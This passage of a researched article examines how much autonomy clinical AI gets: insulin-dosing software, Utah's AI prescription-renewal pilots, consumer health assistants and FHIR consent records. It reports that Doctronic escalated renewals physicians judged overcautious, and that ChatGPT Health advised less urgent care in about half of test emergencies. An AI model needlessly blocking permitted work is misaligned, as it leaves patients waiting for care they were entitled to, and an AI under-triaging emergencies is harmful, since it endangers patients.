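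The FDA does not identify the language model or say exactly how the two cloud services divide the work. Innolitics infers from the company's patents that the model turns conversation into structured facts and passes them to rules the clinician has configured. Steptoe, another law firm, likewise describes a locked-down dosing algorithm and a language model that handles the conversation. Both descriptions fit the FDA's requirement that later software changes keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

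UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, lists more of the limits. A single adjustment cannot raise or lower the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. The step from 10 units to 12 in the invented plan is a 20% increase. The software can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can lower it daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

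The patient records whether she has symptoms, which UpDoc does not try to diagnose. If the clinician's plan covers a symptom, the software follows the plan, which may mean a new dose or a lock. When locked, the software stops giving dosing instructions and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It also locks if she reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover. In other situations, the software can tell her to eat something sweet or contact her clinic, depending on the clinician's settings.

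Locking is a sensible response to a gap like the one in the invented plan, because the software stops where it has no instruction. But the patient still has to decide about tonight's insulin, and she now has to reach someone who can help her.

### What the FDA had to go on

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. UpDoc was compared with Hygieia's d-Nav, which also uses glucose readings to calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. The clinical studies entry in the FDA's decision summary is "Not applicable", and the company wrote in its own summary, "No clinical testing was performed."

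UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies. In the usability studies, people with type 2 diabetes and clinicians carried out the tasks that safety depends on. The FDA concluded that both groups could use the product without making mistakes serious enough to compromise safety or treatment.

UpDoc's equivalence to d-Nav is a reasonable argument for the dosing arithmetic, since both do much the same calculation, but a weaker one for the conversation, where the products differ most. d-Nav patients enter numbers on a keypad, while UpDoc patients can say them aloud to a language model. The FDA's published documents don't report how often the recorded number differs from the spoken one.

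### An earlier trial with a smart speaker

A randomized trial tested the same general idea with a different system. Nayak and Vakili, who later co-founded UpDoc, ran it with colleagues at four Stanford primary care clinics between March 2021 and December 2022. They built a voice assistant on Amazon's Alexa that followed fixed rules taken from the guidelines of two American endocrinology associations. The trial ended before the current generation of chatbots had spread.

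The team enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust once-daily insulin, and randomly assigned 16 of them to the assistant. For each of these patients, a clinician used a web portal to approve a starting dose, a target range and instructions for adjustment. The patient then talked to the speaker for about two minutes a day, reported the morning reading and the insulin taken, and heard the next dose. Clinicians adjusted the other 16 patients' doses in the usual way, and those patients got a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

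| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the blood sugar target | 13 of 16 (81%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
| Change in average fasting reading | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

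The assistant probably worked because it adjusted doses more than four times as often. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, so the extra adjustments did not require extra visits. Clinicians still had to give them some attention, and changed the plan once for 4 of the 16 patients. Three of those changes adjusted settings such as the target range or maximum dose, and one increased the dose.

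These are large differences from a very small trial. Nayak and colleagues point out that most of the data came from the patients themselves, that many usual-care logs were incomplete, and that the usual-care group got worse, which may exaggerate the benefit. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but because only 16 people used the assistant, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in six over eight weeks.

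The trial also compared frequent with infrequent adjustment, so it can't show how much the software contributed. Nayak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients safely adjusted their own insulin by following a rule. The same rule on paper, with a weekly call from a nurse, might have achieved much of the improvement.

Vakili describes the trial's assistant as a research system distinct from UpDoc. The hospitals now introducing UpDoc aren't relying on the plan alone either. Vakili says physicians are still double-checking the system because surprises come up in ordinary clinics that don't come up in studies.

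### Questions the plan did not foresee

Insulin suits a standing plan unusually well. The patient can measure the result at home every morning, doctors broadly agree on the target, and the dose changes in small steps, so a slightly wrong dose tends to show up in the next few readings. Some other treatments share these features, and Nayak and colleagues suggest later extending the approach to high blood pressure and heart failure.

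For the woman with the cough, a doctor could write a plan that raises her lisinopril dose until her home blood pressure readings reach a target, but it would help with her cough only if the doctor had anticipated that symptom. If her software followed UpDoc's rule for symptoms outside the plan, it would lock and tell her to seek medical attention. That is safe, but she would again have to wait for the clinic. How much work a plan saves would depend largely on how many times the software locks, and UpDoc's clearance documents don't give that number.

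The doctor can prevent some locks by adding more conditions, but few doctors have time to list every side effect of every medicine for every patient. They will probably accept a template and change a number or two, so much of the plan will come from the company or a professional association. This may be fine, since a good guideline can be better than what a tired doctor would write from scratch, but it weakens the claim that the patient's own doctor decided what the software may say.

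Even a correct measurement can lead to an unsafe dose. Steroid tablets, which doctors prescribe for asthma attacks among other things, raise blood sugar while the patient takes them. Fixed rules with no field for steroids would respond to the high readings by adding insulin, and the dose could be dangerously high once the patient finished the tablets. A language model with the patient's whole record in its context might catch this. One could combine the designs, with the model looking for anything outside the plan and the rules computing the dose. The safety of that arrangement would depend on the model recognising exceptions, because the rules would keep computing doses as usual if it missed one.

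The plan itself may also be wrong or out of date, and no amount of correct arithmetic will fix that.

Companies have reasons to go beyond narrow tasks. Vakili gives starting and stopping medicines and arranging follow-up tests as examples of work for clinical AI. DHInsights notes that the clearance covers only insulin doses within the clinician's limits. Steptoe expects each later product to let the language model make a little more of the decision.

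### MODI works without a clinician's settings

A newer insulin product leaves more to the software, though a language model still doesn't decide the dose. In September 2026 the FDA cleared MODI, a prescription app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin at meals. The app uses continuous glucose monitor readings and the patient's injection record to send dose recommendations directly to the patient's phone. *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the doctor does not have to configure initial settings or approve each change. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) presents this as relief for clinics whose inboxes are already full.

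DreaMed's earlier product, endo.digital, involved the doctor much more. According to Innolitics, the software sends its recommendations to the physician, who can approve, reject or change them before the patient gets a new plan.

| Product | Who sets the dosing limits for the patient | Who approves each change |
|---|---|---|
| endo.digital | The physician, who can change any recommendation | The physician |
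| UpDoc | The clinician, in the portal | Nobody, if it is within the plan |
| MODI | The company's algorithm | Nobody |

MODI has no standing plan because no clinician writes instructions for the individual patient. The doctor decides whether to prescribe the app, and the algorithm makes the judgements that a clinician would enter in UpDoc. If most clinicians would have accepted the default settings, patients may lose little. But a doctor who knows that a patient lives alone and has fainted from low blood sugar can't set a more cautious target for her in advance.

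DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed’s MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026) provides some clinical evidence for MODI from one hospital in Slovenia. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over about three months, fell by 0.38 percentage points, and by 0.88 points among people who started above 8%. The company reported no serious adverse events related to the device. Its announcement doesn't include the number of participants or results for a comparison group, so the improvement could partly reflect the extra attention people get in a study.

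In a second study, registered as *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*, DreaMed Diabetes plans to follow 102 people for 13 weeks at several centres. All of them will use MODI, so it will also lack a comparison group.

A comparison group matters because more adaptive dosing does not always give better results. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* includes a randomized trial of ABC4D, software that adapts mealtime insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. Among the 33 participants analyzed, ABC4D controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. They accepted 78.7% of its mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the calculator's, which may partly explain the result.

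The entry rules for MODI's 102-person study also indicate how much a doctor has to know about a patient before handing over the dosing to the software. They exclude people who are pregnant, have unstable heart disease or end-stage kidney disease, or have had more than one severe episode of low blood sugar in the past six months. They also exclude anyone who has taken steroid tablets or injections in the previous two weeks or plans to take them during the study. In ordinary care, the prescribing doctor would have to do this screening, and a patient could still start steroids months after passing it.

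## Advice and prescription renewals without prior approval

MODI's algorithm determines insulin doses without a clinician's settings, but a doctor still has to prescribe the app. In Utah, patients answer questions about their medicines in a program called Doctronic, which recommends whether to renew a prescription. The state plans to let the program send renewals to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them. State officials treat prior review as a requirement they can relax as evidence builds up. Many defenders of consumer assistants would skip it entirely because they think patients are entitled to their own assistant, which may read their medical record and answers without a doctor's prior review.

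### Supervision that loosens with experience

Hospitals train doctors in much the same way. A senior doctor first approves a trainee's decisions in advance, then reviews them afterwards, and eventually stops checking most of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, includes an AI licence modelled on a physician's among its ideas for long-term regulation. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and after that the licensing division could take action against it.

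Prescription renewals are a natural place to start, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and picked the drug. Delay also does harm, since a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may go weeks without them. Utah officials cite an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Renewal software could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, a share that includes people who can't afford the drug.

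### What Doctronic may renew

The pilot runs under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed the previous October. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for twelve months, with one possible extension. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

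The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common tablets for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as inhalers and contraceptives. A few, such as melatonin and vitamin E, don't need a prescription. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. State officials say it also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that claim is debatable.

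Lisinopril is on the list, so the woman with the cough could use Doctronic when her tablets run out. She would go through these steps:

1. She creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She photographs the bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name is hers and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
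4. It asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses, other medicines or overdue blood tests.
5. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the software sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

The software must escalate a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the medicine. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. If the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of escalating to a physician.

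The woman's cough should come up in the fourth step, and a new side effect is a good reason to involve a physician. But she may assume the cough is from a cold and not mention it. The pharmacy network would not show it either, because it records which drugs she collected.

### The three phases

In Phase One, the signed agreement requires a Utah-licensed physician to review every renewal "for the first 250 patients" before it goes to the pharmacy. Some reports give the threshold as 250 in each class of drug, but the agreement has no separate count by class. With nine classes on the drug list, that would have required 2,250 patients. The 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, and most presumably take the popular ones, so the pilot could leave Phase One before a doctor has checked any renewals of some rarer drugs.

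Phase Two covers the next 1,000 patients. The software sends each renewal straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews it afterwards. Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a 10% sample review, but under the agreement sampling starts only in Phase Three, when physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter.

The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Officials therefore have to decide for themselves whether the results justify moving to the next phase.

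Little evidence was available at the start. Doctronic's application cites a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Those patients had new complaints, and whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months is a different kind of question. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes a commentary in the journal *JAMA Health Forum*, also describes the evidence before launch as limited. It raises another problem that agreement rates wouldn't measure. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in for a check-up, and a patient whose renewals arrive automatically may miss it.

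### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new blood tests.

Press reports give two agreement rates for the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%, and both are correct. The first physician to review the case agreed with the software 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and the case went to a second physician, who usually thought that information unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of all cases.

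The 91% figure is the better measure of how well the software performed, because the second review could only raise the score. No second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted, though one might have objected to some of them.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* has the results for escalated cases. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly like this:

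| What Doctronic did | What the first physician thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

The state's office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would help the 9 patients in the last row, but it could also turn some of the 19 justified escalations into renewals, and the published figures don't show how many.

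The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. They also can't have reviewed very many cases, since Phase One covers only 250 patients and the pilot was still in it about seven months after launch. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation. According to its slides for the medical board, reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other, which is encouraging if the independent reviewers find the same.

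An earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the software and physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor-to-moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

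That safety record comes from the software and a physician working together. In Phase One, the physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the absence of serious incidents is only indirect evidence about what would happen in Phase Two.

### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they rejected the idea that renewals are clerical work. A clinician who renews a drug is supposed to check for side effects, interactions and whether the dose still suits the patient. A patient who keeps getting refills without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

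The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the design before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The officials reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to look at the data with them.

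The state defended the pilot by citing physician review. That is a good answer to the request for an immediate halt, but later phases will remove this review, and the board's main objection was to renewals without a clinician's judgement. Officials did say that the software would have to prove safe before each step, and that it asks patients about the same things a physician would.

The office later set up a joint working group with the board, so relations seem to have improved. But other organisations took up the objection. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals often need individual judgement, for instance when blood tests are overdue or another doctor has added a medicine. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

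ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) carries an Associated Press report in which Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah has in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of examinations and supervised work first. That standard is close to the "digital residency" in the state's slides, although Doctronic's period of full prior review covers 250 patients, while a medical residency lasts at least three years.

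### Whether the AI must see the patient's record

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that the record contains much that pharmacy data doesn't, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A doctor may have told the patient at a recent visit to stop taking a drug, while the prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data.

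The office considered three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A, a hard requirement | Retrieve the record from another provider, or hold a free video visit and start a record of its own, before any AI renewal | Shuts out patients who have no accessible record and don't want a visit |
| B, encouragement | Recommend record access or a free video visit on the patient's first or second use, and log the reason if the patient declines | Some renewals go ahead without a record |
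| C, no change | Nothing new | Leaves the information gap as it was |

It chose B partly because a hard requirement might exclude many people. About 10% to 25% of US adults have no primary care provider, depending on the estimate, and the figure for Utah is 22.1% according to one source. People without a provider are also the most likely to need another way to get a renewal.

The office also argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. In many practices, a covering clinician working through a queue looks only briefly at each request. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to obtain the record would hold it to a higher standard than any of these. Logging why patients decline would also help the state learn what prevents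 records from reaching the people who need them.

The memorandum acknowledges the weak point in these comparisons. A pharmacist can talk to the customer in person and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, but Doctronic has only a text conversation. An up-to-date record is also most useful in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

The office's claim that a hard requirement would add little safety is less convincing. The office argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a record matters most. Yet its own examples of useful record data include kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins, both of which are on the list. Lisinopril is another example, because doctors normally check kidney function and potassium in patients who take it. If the woman's latest kidney test was poor and nobody has told her, she can't report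 the result to Doctronic, and the pharmacy network won't provide it.

In the same memorandum, the office proposed much stricter rules for some riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted screening questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file before release. Short courses of steroids would never qualify for automatic renewal, and the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For a handful of drugs, the state's proposal came close to Option A, and it's fair to ask why metformin isn't among them. The office also wanted changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice.

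### More pilots, and outside evaluators

Utah has since approved several other pilots, including one in which Legion's software renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software may not handle controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must pass the patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

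In the autumn the state went beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla, an app that can write first prescriptions for adults with mild or moderate acne. It offers only creams and other treatments for the skin, and uses photographs of the face and structured answers to choose among those the company has approved beforehand. It resembles a standing plan, except that the same plan applies to every patient. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations.

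Two further pilots had not begun when the October report came out. In one, August AI would renew routine prescriptions, and in the other, Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review.

The stages differ between companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the terms for Legion.

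| Pilot | Approval beforehand | Review of every case afterwards | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Monthly review of 5–10% |
| Legion | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement needed | Next 1,000 requests, 99% agreement needed | Ongoing samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |

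Legion's thresholds are a clear improvement because they commit the state to a number before anyone has seen the results. Legion can leave its first stage only if reviewers disagree with the software on no more than four of 250 requests. Doctronic would have missed that mark at either of its published rates, 91% or the more generous 97%. But a pass mark gives the company's reviewers a reason to agree with the software, which makes it more important that somebody else checks their work.

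Utah has started to arrange outside evaluation, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), published on 5 October. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) names University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organisations that have signed contracts to test AI tools and report back. The advisory group in the state's slides includes Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who wrote the critical commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group, says in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) that the biggest obstacle, ahead of policy, is the lack of proof that the tools work.

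Utah also can't waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's report, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review before launch, and whether federal law lets anything other than a licensed human prescribe. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

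### The case for an assistant of one's own

Utah's approach still assumes that some authority should decide when the software may act alone. Defenders of consumer assistants start from how hard it can be for patients to reach a doctor. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for a first appointment, and Doctronic's application reports a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of all but five of the state's counties. Prior review doesn't help someone who has no doctor to do it. If the woman with the cough has no doctor to see on Thursday, her alternatives to the assistant may be a search engine or her sister's advice.

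Some people who ask an AI health assistant a question at midnight don't need a doctor. They want to know whether a side effect is common, or what a word in a test result means. If a clinician had to review every tailored answer, these people would join the same queue as the seriously ill, and both groups would wait longer.

Patient autonomy is another argument for allowing advice without prior approval. Patients in the United States have a legal right to copies of most of their own records, and adults may stop taking a prescribed drug without anyone's permission. It seems odd to let them make that decision but forbid them a tailored opinion on it until a professional has approved the wording. An independent assistant may also be better than a clinic's own at telling patients that their doctor might have missed something. Doctors sometimes attribute a cough caused by lisinopril to a virus.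 If the same doctor must approve the assistant's answer, the patient may never hear that the drug could be the cause. Google's trial with actors also found that physicians' edits don't always improve an answer.

The autonomy argument is persuasive about the patient's right to ask, but it does less to justify what a company may sell her. People can choose their own medicines in a pharmacy, but manufacturers still have to show that those medicines are safe, largely because buyers can't check for themselves. People who use an assistant can't check its safety either. A patient who has the right to use an assistant may also still not have meaningfully consented to what the company does with her record. The access argument depends even more on quality, because fast advice is better than none only if it is usually sound and, above all, if the assistant identifies urgent cases.

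### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 answers with physicians' triage judgements.

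ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly. Its failures included telling patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) or imminent respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

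The woman taking lisinopril could have either kind of emergency. If her lips and tongue swelled, the assistant would probably send her to hospital, because that is a well-known warning sign. Fluid on the lungs from a weak heart is much more like the cases ChatGPT Health got wrong, because it can begin as a cough and some breathlessness at night, and she might mention that her husband thinks it's only a cold.

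OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product. This objection has some merit, because the researchers presented a complete case and asked for a choice from fixed categories of urgency, whereas a real assistant can ask whether the patient is getting worse. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro et al., 2026) examined the effect of format. Five general-purpose models received a smaller set of cases, sometimes in the style of an exam and sometimes as messages that a patient might write. The natural messages raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Some models chose too low a category when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words.

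So the 52% probably overstates how often the product would have failed in an ordinary conversation. But the follow-up didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and researchers still supplied its patient messages. Real patients leave things out, and a frightened person may describe chest pain as indigestion. OpenAI has also changed the product and its models since the original test soon after the January launch, so neither paper gives the error rate of the assistant people use today.

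Testing the defenders' comparison with having no assistant would also require a different kind of study, one that measures whether people with access to an assistant reach hospital sooner or later than similar people without it. Neither triage paper includes such a study. Parduhn (2026) reports in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* that Apple and OpenEvidence, which makes an AI reference tool for doctors, have begun a study of conversational health AI. They plan to examine the quality of the answers and what makes consumers trust them, among other things. Apple may use the results in its own products.

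### Clinicians who govern the system

Included Health provides virtual care to people through their employers and health plans. Its assistant answers members without a clinician approving each message. Clinicians govern the system as a whole and take over the cases it escalates.

Clinicians who govern a system set general rules for what the assistant may tell members and when it must hand over to a person, rather than writing a standing plan for each patient. Because they spend their time on these rules and on the members who need a person, the arrangement can serve far more people than prior review could. A member with a simple question gets an immediate answer, as she would from a consumer assistant.

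Included Health's main advantage over a free-standing chatbot is that it can refer a patient to its own clinicians, so the same organisation can answer her question and then treat her. It can also find out what happened to her, which a company that only sells a chatbot usually can't. However, people get its services through an employer or insurer, and many of those who find it hardest to see a doctor have neither.

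Included Health's assistant, like any other, can escalate only the cases it recognises as serious, and missed emergencies were the main failure in the ChatGPT Health test. The governing clinicians can reduce this risk with fixed rules, such as sending every report of breathlessness to a nurse regardless of the model's output. Each rule adds to the nurses' workload, and if the rules are broad enough, members will again have to wait for a clinician.

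## What patients agree to and how consent is recorded

When no clinician checks an assistant's advice beforehand, more depends on what the patient has agreed to. She usually agrees by pressing one button, which can cover several permissions, some of which she might have refused if asked about each separately.

### Five permissions behind one button

The woman with the cough might want advice but refuse to share her record, or share it but object to a company training models on it. The table lists these permissions separately and shows how ChatGPT's health feature treated each in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* and *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

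| Permission | ChatGPT's health feature |
|---|---|
| To advise her | Needs no connected record. With one, ChatGPT can also send updates she didn't ask for |
| To read her record | She chooses which accounts to connect |
| To send information back to her doctor | Not possible. ChatGPT can't change the clinic's record |
| To keep or share her data | OpenAI keeps synced data until she disconnects the account, and may pass data to its service providers |
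| To train models on it | Not on synced records, but possibly on chats about them, depending on a setting |

Most privacy screens deal with the last four, but the medical risk comes from the first. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) describes the case of Scott Winters, a former pastor who asked ChatGPT about his symptoms for weeks before a massive blood clot in his lungs in July 2025. Winters survived and is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot called a new tenderness "not something dangerous". He hadn't connected any records, so no consent process for records would have made a difference.

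A patient may also want advice without sharing her record, and Utah's preferred option for Doctronic includes logging why patients decline. If an assistant sends information back to the clinic, such as a report that she has stopped taking her tablet, her doctor learns something useful, but the report may stay in her chart for years.

### Whether the doctor has agreed

Doctors' consent matters too, because an assistant may repeat their instructions, apply them to other people or imitate how they write. A doctor who enters insulin settings in UpDoc knows that the software will apply them to that patient, and so has clearly agreed to that use. A doctor who writes an ordinary visit note has agreed to much less, but a patient who gets a copy may show it to anyone or enter it into a chatbot, and it would be odd to let the doctor veto that.

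Using the advice for other patients is harder to defend. "Keep taking the lisinopril despite the cough" may be right for someone with a weak heart and wrong for another patient, whom the doctor never considered. If the software imitates the doctor, a patient may also believe her own doctor has read her message. A clinic that trains software on a doctor's old replies should get that doctor's explicit agreement, because patients can't authorize software to write in the doctor's name. It should decide beforehand what happens when the doctor leaves. It would also need a basis for using the patient information in those replies, because the doctor can't consent to training on a patient's behalf.

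### Consent as fields in a record

Software can enforce a patient's consent only if the patient's choices are recorded in a format it can compare with each request for data. A signed paper form doesn't allow this. One such format is the Consent resource in FHIR, the medical record format published by HL7, the organisation behind the most widely used standards for exchanging health data. FHIR calls each kind of record a resource.

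Suppose the woman with the cough also sees a psychiatrist, who treats her bipolar disorder with lithium. On 1 September she lets an assistant see her medicines for six months, but not her psychiatric notes. Her consent record might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the consent is in force | Active |
| Subject and grantor | Whom it concerns, and who gives permission | The patient, in both cases |
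| Grantee | Who agrees to comply | The company that runs the assistant |
| Controller | Who enforces it | Her clinic |
| Period | How long it lasts | 1 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Decision | The default answer, permit or deny | Deny |
| Provision: actor | Who gets the exception | The assistant |
| Provision: action and purpose | What it may do, and why | Read, for her treatment |
| Provision: resource type | Which kind of data | Prescriptions |

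A separate field, the data period, limits how old or recent the shared data may be. A patient could use it to share this year's prescriptions but not those from 2015. The consent record can also include a copy of the form she signed and show who confirmed her choice with her.

HL7's *Resource Consent*, a draft of the next version, explains how the exceptions combine. A provision applies only if all its conditions match, but when two provisions are side by side, matching either one is enough. The assistant's request to read prescriptions for her treatment matches every condition, so the answer is permit. A request for a psychiatric note has the wrong resource type, and a request for prescriptions to train a model has the wrong purpose, so both get the default answer, deny. A provision can also contain its own exceptions, and each level reverses the answer of the level above.

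She could have chosen "permit" as the default and made an exception for anything with a psychiatric label. The assistant could then see her blood tests and heart scans, but her psychiatric history would stay private only if someone had labelled every document that mentions it. If her family doctor mentions her bipolar disorder in a note about her blood pressure, that note probably has no such label, so the assistant would see it.

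Neither version really keeps the diagnosis secret, because anyone who sees lithium on her medicine list can make a good guess at what her psychiatrist writes about.

The standard is less developed for AI. Moehrke's draft guide, *Consent About AI*, covers how a patient can allow AI to support decisions about her care, refuse training on her data, or allow training only after identifying details are removed. She can apply these choices to AI in general or to one named system. HL7 has a separate purpose code for training, but a clinic's server can check only the purpose stated in a request. It can't detect whether a company that requests data "for treatment" later trains on it.

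The format could also record a doctor's choices. A practitioner can be the grantor, and one option selects all the data written by a particular author, so a clinic could record that nobody may train AI on Dr Lee's notes. However, the format is mainly meant for patients' choices. Whether Dr Lee has any right to refuse would depend on the law and the employment contract.

HL7 has fully modeled only consent to the use of information. Its Consent resource is also meant to cover consent to treatment, which carries the medical risk, but HL7 has not finished that model.

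Real networks may also support only part of the standard. HL7's *Da Vinci Health Record Exchange (HRex)*, a US specification for exchanging records, prohibits exceptions based on sensitivity labels and leaves such rules to a general policy. A patient whose network follows it couldn't use a label to withhold her psychiatric notes.

### Access tokens and the log

HL7 leaves enforcement of the consent record to the access controls on the clinic's server, which usually use tokens. The patient signs in to her clinic's portal, sees what the assistant is asking for and approves it. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant must present with every request. The token lists its *scopes*, the kinds of data the assistant can access.

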